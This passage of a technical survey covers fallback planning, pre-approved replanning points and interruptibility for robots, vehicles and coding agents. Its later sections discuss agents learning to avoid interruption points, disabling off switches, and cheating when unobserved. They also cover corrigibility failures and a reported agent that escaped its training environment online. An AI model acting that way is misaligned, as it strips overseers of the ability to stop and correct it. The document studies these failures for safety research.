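The gate also maximizes an average score, so it will risk disaster if the expected gain is large enough. In the Pac-Man example, it should plan for four frames even with an 11% chance that a ghost ends the game. If being caught subtracted 1,000 points, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 12% to about 0.7%. None of the game-playing methods guarantees that the fallback policy will avoid dead ends while the planner works.

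A developer could add a safety check to the gate. Before planning for $k$ frames, the agent would compute $p^f_{k-1}(s)$, the risk from the $k-1$ fallback actions, and rule out any $k$ whose risk exceeds a set limit. The check would need a model that includes the relevant dangers, and the agent would also have to check the planned action that follows.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) provides a guarantee of this kind for a drone. A fast detector compares what the drone sees with its earlier experience. If something looks unusual, such as another drone on the landing pad, a slower language model decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several recovery plans, such as landing in a field or car park.

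The danger is that the drone will fly past the car park while the language model is deciding. To prevent this, the drone computes all $d$ recovery plans together and requires them to start with the same actions. If $u^i_{t+j}$ is the control that plan $i$ applies $j$ steps from now, and the language model needs at most $K$ steps, then

$$u^1_{t+j} = u^2_{t+j} = \dots = u^d_{t+j} \quad \text{for } j = 0, \dots, K-1$$

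While the drone waits for the language model to pick a plan, it follows actions shared by all the candidate plans, so it can still complete whichever one is picked. It usually slows down, because that keeps those plans feasible. The shared actions are a fallback policy that the planner has already checked.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the language model had chosen. A method that ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery plan only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

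Sinha and colleagues prove that their method works if the drone starts with a workable recovery plan, behaves as its model predicts, has recovery areas where it can stay safely, and gets an answer within $K$ steps. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. In separate timing tests, GPT-4 averaged almost 19 seconds when it reasoned step by step. The drone would need to keep its recovery plans available for that long, which is much harder when flying fast unless it has somewhere to hover.

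*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that shortens the wait by doing its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, one model looks for possible landing places, such as empty roofs, which takes about six seconds. Another lists kinds of danger, such as fire or people nearby, which takes between 4 and 16 seconds. The drone stores the results, so when an alarm sounds, it only has to check which areas are dangerous and plan a route around them. This takes about 1.3 seconds in total.

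This approach doesn't require engineers to mark every landing place by hand, but it handles only landing places and danger zones that don't move. A roof is a good fallback if it stays empty, but a gap in moving traffic may close before the vehicle needs it.

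## Whether people should approve replanning points in advance

The drone that looks for empty roofs chooses its own landing places, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that an agent should replan only in states that its user has approved in advance as safe for replanning. The user can approve a single state or a class of states with certain features.

Their own method is less strict, because it starts from a list of risky features and lets the agent replan anywhere else, including places nobody has thought about. If nobody considered the pavement outside a fire station, for example, the sidewalk robot could stop there under this method but not under a list of approved points. Approval is more cautious in this respect, like a safety predicate that treats every unrecognized state as "unknown".

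An approval rule alone can't keep the agent safe, because the robot can still slide into the street. The robot can then obey the rule only if it already has an action that leads towards an approved place. That action might come from a 0/1 reduced model or a fallback policy.

### What a person can approve

The simplest form of approval is a list of particular places, such as a courtyard and the forecourt of a depot. This is practical for a robot with a fixed route, but most agents have too many states to list. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states. A rule that fixes three of those features, such as "on the pavement, well back from the kerb, not in front of an entrance", approves $2^7 = 128$ states at once, including any bad ones.

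Permission can also depend on circumstances. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) studies which features of its surroundings an agent may change. In one example, a robot may leave interior doors open as long as the exterior doors stay closed. In another, it may open a door if it closes the door again before the task ends. Approvals for replanning could take similar forms, such as permission to stop in a car park until the gates close at six, or in a loading bay for a limited time.

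A developer can calculate such a time limit from $p_n(s)$, the risk of waiting $n$ steps in state $s$. If the developer accepts a risk of at most $\epsilon$ per pause, the longest acceptable pause is the largest $n$ for which

$$p_n(s) \le \epsilon$$

If each second in the loading bay carries a 0.01% risk and $\epsilon$ is 0.3%, the robot may stay for 30 seconds.

### Where approvals come from

Experts can write rules before the agent starts work. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that is at first allowed to drive unsupervised only on highways, in daylight and in clear weather. Their system then adjusts its permissions based on human feedback. They warn that the first permissions may be too generous, because even developers trying to be cautious can overestimate a system's competence from early tests.

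Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest learning from human demonstrations. This would save people from putting their knowledge into words, but a demonstration shows where someone stopped and not why. For example, a driver who waits in a traffic lane at a red light relies on the signal to hold back the crossing traffic. An agent that overlooks the signal might learn that traffic lanes are good places to stop.

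The agent can also ask the user which features it may change. Zhang and colleagues sort features into those the agent may change (free), those it must not change (locked), and those whose status it doesn't know (unknown). The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so the agent looks for the few questions most likely to be useful.

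In their example, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. Other paths require it to open a door or move boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, two of the doors or any of the three boxes. It works out that, whatever the user allowed, it would never need to change one of these doors and one of the boxes, so only the other four features are worth asking about.

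To choose among these, the robot considers how much it might regret each question. Let $c$ be the set of features that the user would really allow it to change, and $u(q,c)$ the value of the robot's best permitted plan after it asks question $q$. The maximum regret is

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

and the robot asks the question for which this is smallest.

An agent could use the same method to choose which replanning points to ask about. Suppose a delivery robot may already stop at its depot, a detour of 10, and can ask about either a church porch, a detour of 2, or a lay-by, a detour of 4. If it asks about the porch, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed the lay-by, so the regret is $10 - 4 = 6$. If it asks about the lay-by, the worst-case regret is $10 - 2 = 8$, so it should ask about the porch.

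Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small grids with ten carpets in random positions. It always found the best question by this criterion and took much less time than comparing every possible question. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few.

This method improves on a safe plan the agent already has. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), considers an agent with no such plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. A robot with no approved stopping place on its route would face a similar problem.

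In both cases, the agent can ask only about features that its model contains.

### Keeping somebody able to act

Stopping at an approved point may not help if neither the agent nor a person can do anything from there. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) discusses machines that can do part of a task alone but may need a person to complete it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that can't climb stairs. Zilberstein calls a state live if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, so a robot behind a closed gate is in a live state if somebody can open the gate.

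The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. In safe mode, a rover keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with the control centre. Curiosity's planner has no model of what people might do, so its designers have to establish whether waiting will help. Zilberstein contrasts this with systems whose planners include human actions. Such a system is "strong" if it always stays in a safe state given a particular model of how people respond. That model should allow for people's delays and mistakes.

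Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, express this mathematically. Let $\psi(s)$ be the set of actors, human or machine, that can control the system in state $s$. The live states are

$$L = \{\,(s,a) : a \in \psi(s)\,\}$$

where $a$ is the actor currently in control. If a car can drive itself only on well-mapped roads, it leaves $L$ when it enters an unmapped road without handing over to its driver.

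The handover can fail. Suppose the car has time to ask the driver three times before the mapped road ends, and each request has an independent 70% chance of success. The chance that the driver doesn't take over is then $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abandon the attempt safely, for example by pulling over. This requires an acceptable stopping place before the mapped road ends, and the car has to start asking early enough that it can still stop there if the driver doesn't take over. Drivers also need time to look around. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers slow down too little for a curve unless they scan it some 5 to 8 seconds beforehand. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 100 to 160 metres in that time.

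*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) likewise calls for a robot to stay in a safe state and alert its operator if a handover fails. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot that hands over control should tell the person what hazard it has detected, what actions are available and how much time is left to respond.

Zilberstein proposes that planners first ensure the system stays in live states and then minimize the cost of reaching the goal. He expects that a fairly small plan can often keep the system safe even if it doesn't yet lead to the goal. For an agent with approved replanning points, this would mean always having a plan for reaching one of them.

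### Reasons to decide in advance

People sometimes know about hazards that the agent can't perceive. Basich and colleagues mention black ice on a sidewalk, which a robot's sensors may miss. They consider it an advantage that their system can respect a limit without knowing the reason for it. The limit still has to depend on something the robot can observe, such as a rule against stopping on the sidewalk when the temperature is close to freezing.

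In an emergency, a robot may not have time to ask a person what to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection because people react too slowly to many collisions and losses of balance. If the robot in the street had to ask its operator where to go, a car might hit it before the answer came. Approving the kerb in advance removes this delay, but the person approving it can't see what the traffic will be like when the robot needs to go there.

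Advance approval also makes the agent more predictable. If delivery robots replan only in marked bays, pedestrians can learn to expect them there, and staff know where to look for a missing one. However, an unexpected event that affects the whole fleet may send every robot to the same few bays. A full bay isn't a safe place for another robot, so the approval should limit how many can use each bay at once.

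### Gaps, changes and mistakes

No list of approved replanning points will include every safe place. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes identifying every negative side effect while designing a system as practically impossible, because agents work in such varied settings. If a good place is missing from the list, the agent treats it as forbidden. This just wastes time if another approved place is close, but it is dangerous if the agent has to keep driving through traffic to find one. Developers can gradually fill the gaps by recording each occasion when the agent had no approved point within reach and asking people about the places it passed.

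Conditions at a place can also change after somebody has approved it. A quiet courtyard may fill up with market stalls on Saturdays. Expiry dates on approvals help with changes that people can foresee. For other changes, the agent can check the place when it arrives and refuse to stop there if something looks wrong. This check should only reject places on the list, never add new ones, because otherwise the agent would again rely on its own incomplete model to judge what is safe.

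People will also approve some places by mistake, and a planner can make these mistakes worse. Suppose a robot has 100 approved places and one is dangerous. If the robot uses them all equally, 1% of its pauses happen there. But if its planner minimizes travel time and the dangerous place is beside the fastest route, that place might account for 20% of pauses. People should therefore spend the most effort checking the places that the agent will use most.

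### A loose list and a strict list

Stricter checks leave the robot fewer places to pause. Suppose pausing in a hazardous state causes an average loss of 500. With a loose list of approved places, the robot can nearly always stop where it is, but 1% of its pauses happen in hazardous states. With a strict list, only 0.1% do, but the robot has to make a detour that adds a loss of 3.

| List | Expected loss from hazards | Detour | Total per pause |
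| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | $0.01 \times 500 = 5$ | 0 | 5 |
| Strict | $0.001 \times 500 = 0.5$ | 3 | 3.5 |

The strict list is better here, but it would be worse if the loss were below about 333, because the burden of the detour would then outweigh the danger it avoids.

The calculation assumes that the robot can always reach a place on the strict list. Suppose it sometimes can't and has to pause wherever it is, with a 10% chance that the spot is hazardous. Such a pause has an expected loss of 50. If the robot has to pause this way more than about 3% of the time, the strict list becomes worse than the loose one.

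The robot could store both lists. With these numbers, it should go to a place on the strict list if the penalty for the detour is less than 4.5, and use the loose list otherwise. The penalty should include any danger on the way.

### Stopping rules on the road

Driverless cars already follow stopping rules that people wrote in advance. A car that shouldn't continue its trip tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", often by pulling over. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The industry document SAE J3016 defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

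On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, and stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Koopman writes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if it hadn't detected a problem with its own motion.

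The car pulled over because it mistook the crash for a side impact (Fortune, 2024). A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, confirms the pullover and the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover.

Pulling over may be a sensible rule after a minor side impact. But a rule based on features works only if the agent recognizes them correctly, and this car hadn't detected that somebody was trapped underneath it. The car had also already stopped, and it was moving again by the time Cruise's remote staff connected to its cameras, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their override before moving again. An approval scheme therefore needs rules about when an agent may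 leave a place where it has stopped, even to go to an approved one.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a different weakness in Waymo's rule for confirmation requests. Nothing in the rule required Waymo to review it as the number of cars grew. Waymo had introduced the requests early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. After the December backlog, it began adapting the rule to its current scale and giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

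It also matters where a car waits for permission. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped before intersections and others in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. We can't tell from videos which of these cars were waiting for an answer. But a car that asks for confirmation before entering an intersection can wait behind the line, where it holds up only the traffic behind it.

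### Approvals for software agents

Software agents, such as programs that write and run code for a user, can often pause safely because a file stays where it is while the agent thinks. Pausing tends to be risky halfway through an operation. Suppose an agent moves money by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If it pauses between the two steps, the money is in neither account. A user could approve replanning before the first step and after the second, but not in between.

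*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that designers must decide what an agent does with unfinished actions when a user stops it. It could abort immediately, finish the current step or undo what it has done. Designers face the same decision when the agent itself chooses to pause. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting users limit an agent's resources, tools and scope without having to specify every action, which is similar to approving replanning points by their features.

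Agents already pause often without a list of approved points. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

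Little direct evidence exists on how well people choose pausing points, but some exists on how well they approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of whole plans. Many of these rejections may have been about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people examine a plan more carefully than a stream of small requests. If so, showing the user all the replanning points once, as part of the plan, may be better than asking at every pause.

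Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product with this check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline in refusals during a session is a reason not to rely on constant permission requests.

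Suppose such a check caught hazardous pauses on the loose list at the same rates and had no other drawbacks. The expected loss per pause would fall from 5 to 4.3 at the testers' rate and to 0.55 at the automated check's rate. The strict list has an expected loss of 3.5, so it would be better than the loose list with a human check but worse than the loose list with the automated one. Real hazards may be much harder to spot than these commands were.

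Users who approve actions in advance often approve too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that allowed certain shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules and sends the commands through the automated check instead. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

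## How approved replanning points affect human interruption

A list of approved points limits where an agent may pause to replan. Developers could apply the same list to interruptions, so that a person's stop order takes effect only when the agent next reaches an approved point. The agent would then always stop in a good place, but it would keep working for a while after somebody told it to stop.

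### Three ways to obey a stop order

An agent can respond to a stop order in at least three ways:

- It can carry on to the next approved point and stop there.
- It can freeze wherever it is.
- It can drop its task at once and carry out a short manoeuvre, which developers have checked in advance, to a place where it can safely wait.

Suppose the approved points are 12 steps apart and an order arrives at a random time. An agent that carries on to the next point takes 6 steps on average to get there, and 12 at most. Uneven spacing makes the average wait longer, because an order is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. If $L$ is the length of a gap, the average wait is

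$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

If the gaps alternate between 4 and 20 steps, their average length is still 12, but the average wait is 8.7 steps and the longest is 20. An agent that has lost its way may never reach an approved point.

| Response | Delay | Physical risk | Incentive if the agent counts interruptions as losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on to an approved point | 6 steps on average, 12 at most | Low after it stops, but any harm it is doing continues until then | Avoid approved points |
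| Freeze | Only the time the order takes to arrive | The risk of waiting in that state, $p_n(s)$ | Avoid supervision or disable the off switch |
| Carry out a manoeuvre | The agent responds at once and comes to rest a few steps later | The risk of the manoeuvre plus the risk of waiting where it ends | Avoid supervision or disable the off switch |

In the earlier street example, the robot's collision risk is 5% per second for standing still and 2% for returning to the kerb. If it freezes and somebody needs a minute to come and move it, it has a 95% chance of being in a collision. Returning to the kerb is a kind of fallback policy, but one that ends the task.

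### Avoiding the places where people interrupt

If people can interrupt an agent only at approved points, the agent may have a reason to avoid them. If passing a point brings a 20% chance of an interruption that reduces the agent's reward by 10, the expected loss is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. A detour around the point that reduces its reward by only 1 is therefore worth taking, and an agent that learns from experience will learn to take it.

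The detour also lengthens the stopping delay. If the agent skips every second point, the gaps grow to 24 steps and the average wait to 12. If it can avoid all the points, a stop order never takes effect. When an order works anywhere, a detour doesn't help the agent, and the longer trip gives people more time to interrupt it. The agent has a reason to detour again if supervisors watch some streets more closely than others.

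*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to stop reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, from learning this kind of avoidance. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

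Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions using three components:

- The function $I(s)$ determines when an interruption may begin, for example when an operator sends a signal or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- The number $\theta_t$ puts an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect at time $t$.
- The policy $\pi^{INT}$ controls the agent during the interruption. It might make the agent step away from the cliff or stop all motion.

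If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The limit $\theta_t$ caps the probability that the agent obeys when somebody presses the button, not how often people press it. It starts below 1 because an agent that people always stopped in the same place might never learn what lies beyond. It then rises towards 1 as the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule $\theta_t = 1 - c/\ln t$, where $c$ is at most 1, rises slowly enough. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of single-step presses after a million steps. The interruption has a new chance to take effect at each step, so holding the button down for two steps would reduce the failure rate to about 0.5%.

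### What safely interruptible agents learn

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that developers can make any policy interruptible by adding an override like this one. But the override may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

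They compare two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate $Q(s,a)$, which here is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, so higher is better. After each action, the agent receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

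Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent really takes next, even if a person imposed it.

At the approved point with a 20% chance of an interruption, Q-learning bases the point's value on the best available action, which is to drive on, so interruptions don't lower that value. Sarsa includes the times when the agent had to stand still, which lowers the value by 2. As a result, only the agent using Sarsa takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also show how to repair Sarsa by replacing $a_{\text{next}}$ in the update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

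The counterexample in the proof is much like the detour. An agent can earn a steady 0.9 per step, or 1 per step on a path where interruptions sometimes force it to take an action worth nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second path is worth 2 in total without interruptions. If interruptions take effect there at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, less than the steady option's 1.8, so an agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives never goes where people can interrupt it.

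*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces small test environments, notes that the result for Q-learning relies on overriding the agent's action. If a person instead carries the robot back to its depot, the robot may treat this as an event in its environment, like a gust of wind, and learn to avoid it.

Many of the agents described earlier plan with an explicit model instead of learning in this way. If that model includes a 20% chance of an interruption at each approved point, the planner will also choose the detour. Avoiding that detour is a rare good reason to leave an outcome out of a reduced model. But the plan then has no action for an interruption, so developers have to supply one separately.

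### Safe to learn from, but not safe to stop

Safe interruptibility concerns how interruptions affect an agent's learning, not whether the agent stops in a safe place. The definition has to hold for every interruption policy, including one that freezes a robot on a railway crossing. Developers can therefore also impose a manoeuvre to a safe place without losing the guarantee.

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out dead ends. Orseau and Armstrong have a result for more general environments, where mistakes can be permanent, but it compares the agent with an ideal one that starts from the same history. If an interruption wrecks the robot, the ideal agent also starts with a wrecked robot, so the comparison doesn't measure the damage.

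Learning well also conflicts with being easy to stop. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to stay near places where an interruption would be harmless. Developers can address this with a fixed rule that the agent must always have a safe manoeuvre available, however unlikely an interruption is.

### Overrides and damage

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to modified actions depends on the exact objective its learning method pursues. Whether the method learns about the best policy, as Q-learning does, or about the policy the agent is following, as Sarsa does, isn't a reliable guide to that response.

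They tested four methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The table shows what each method most often learned to do.

| Learning method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
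| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action really taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn more | Yes | No |

No method behaved well in both environments. The agents that didn't adapt to the supervisor's overrides also didn't adapt to the damage they did to themselves. A delivery robot trained the same way might leave its off switch alone but fail to learn that a pothole ruins its steering.

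Langlois and Everitt explain that developers can sometimes get an agent to respond well to both human stops and damage by recording them differently. Developers can record a human stop as an override, which the agent ignores when it learns, and damage as a change in the state of the world, which the agent takes into account.

In another test, a supervisor ran each agent's policy in a simulation and intervened in the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Approved replanning points could create a similar problem if people check on the agent only at those points, because the agent could learn to behave well only there.

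The convergence proofs assume that the agent stores a separate value for each combination of state and action and tries every combination infinitely often. Neither assumption is realistic for a robot in traffic, and a large neural network may not behave like the agents in these grids.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes making it appear to an interrupted agent that it is still acting and earning reward, so that it has no loss of reward to learn from. But if a robot is misled into registering that it kept driving during the interruption, its estimate of its position will be wrong, and it would need new observations before it could safely replan.

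### When an agent has a reason to wait for a person

Instead of hiding the loss from the agent, developers can try to give it a reason to accept interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If $U$ is the action's value to the person and she always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is

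$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

which is never negative.

Suppose the robot thinks its new plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $8 - 4 = 4$ on average. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 8 if she always allows a good plan and stops a bad one. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so the robot should still wait unless she is wrong more than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

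The game leaves out what happens while the robot waits. In the earlier street example, each second of waiting has an expected loss of 5. If the person takes one second to answer and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth only $8 - 5 = 3$, and the robot does better by acting at once. At an approved point, where waiting is nearly harmless, the robot still has a good reason to let the person decide. Approved points can therefore make an agent more willing to defer to people, as long as people can also stop it elsewhere.

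The result also depends on the game consisting of a single decision and on the person's choice being the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. The robot must also be uncertain over the right set of possible rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that mistakes in how programmers specify these rewards can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, if they leave out the possibility that the plan is worth −20, the robot has no incentive to wait.

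### Making an agent indifferent to interruption

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, shut it down or change its goals. They list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
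4. Any other agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent that takes a detour around approved points violates the second requirement. One possible remedy is to compensate it for the interruption. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent then maximizes

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

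where the correction $f$ makes the two cases equally valuable on average. In the detour example, an interruption that costs the agent 10 comes with a compensation of 10, so the approved point is as attractive as if nobody ever stopped the agent there. The detour would only lose it 1.

Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown mechanism working. The agent will take an underpass to save one second, even if doing so cuts off the radio link that carries stop orders. A larger penalty for failing to shut down doesn't change this, because the correction cancels it out.

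Compensation can also give the agent a reason to cause interruptions. In one example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, the expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the only case without a shutdown is heads, which is worth 10. Compensation makes the shutdown case worth the same, so the plan is worth 10. A delivery robot with this utility would gain by arranging for someone to interrupt it whenever it got stuck in traffic.

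Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five requirements. Their analysis assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is capable enough to consider tampering with the button. Today's delivery robots may never generate a plan to build such an arm, but a route planner could easily choose the underpass.

### The delay before a stop takes effect

Even an order to freeze takes time to work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that stops the output of models used in research within 35 seconds of an order. The company gives more detail in *Control Room*, named after the system. Control Room tracks the jobs that run models across OpenAI's research computers, including jobs that train or test agents. The system also stops model output if it fails.

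凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system identifies the job to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed because the software keeps a temporary copy of these permissions, which may be out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

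The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, the final 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. A faster off switch would have made little difference there unless somebody had also decided to use it sooner.

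Refusing further output freezes the agent wherever it happens to be. The agent can't choose new actions, but a program it has already started may keep running unless something else stops it. For physical machines, a delay of 35 seconds would be far too long. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 700 metres in that time, so someone might order a stop while the car is on an empty road and the order might take effect on a level crossing. Because the person can't know exactly where the machine will be, the machine needs a way to choose a safe stopping place when the order arrives.

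### Interrupting a model in mid-thought

A language model can be interrupted in the middle of its reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to corrections and requests to hurry, and also cut off the models' reasoning and made them answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher when the interruption came later, so the models behaved roughly like anytime algorithms, unlike R1 in the games described earlier.

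However, some models kept reasoning inside their final answers after an early interruption on a hard problem, which made those answers up to ten times as long as usual. When Wu and colleagues made the models go straight to writing code, the models often continued their reasoning in the comments. Prompting one of the models to reason in brief drafts didn't solve this. On programming problems, an interruption 30% of the way through still made its answers about six times as long.

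A developer therefore can't reliably stop a model by telling it that its thinking time is over. A system outside the model has to limit or refuse its output, as Control Room does.

Wu and colleagues also tried interrupting at the ends of sentences and found similar results to interrupting mid-sentence. If the person wants to correct the task rather than end it, the model can often continue from where it was. With a note confirming the correction, this usually took fewer tokens than starting again. The models had no tools in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens when someone interrupts an agent halfway through changing a database.

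### Whether approval should ever limit a person

One proposal is that approval should limit only the pauses an agent chooses, never a person's right to interrupt it. The main argument is that people write the list of approved points in advance, but often interrupt because of something they didn't foresee. If the list could delay an interruption, an error in the list would also weaken people's ability to correct it.

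The objection to an immediate halt is that it can do harm. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that is constructing a building when it receives a shutdown signal. If the agent stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started to build, parts of the agent will have to stay active for hours or days.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much harm the agent does before it stops. Let $h$ be the harm per step, and suppose, as before, that stopping in a hazardous place causes an average loss of 500. Suppose also that 10% of the places where the agent might freeze are hazardous, compared with 1% of the places where a three-step manoeuvre ends and 0.1% of approved points. If the agent keeps doing harm until it stops, the expected losses are as follows.

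| Harm per step | Carry on to an approved point: $6h + 0.5$ | Manoeuvre: $3h + 5$ | Freeze: $50$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 120.5 | 65 | 50 |

With these numbers, carrying on to an approved point is best if $h$ is below 1.5, the manoeuvre is best if $h$ is between 1.5 and 15, and freezing is best if $h$ is above 15. The agent may judge poorly which case applies, since it might not be doing the harm if it recognized it. The person giving the order often knows more, so she should be able to choose among the three options. A sensible default is the manoeuvre, with a separate command that freezes the agent at once, even during the manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre itself may need stopping, as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over did.

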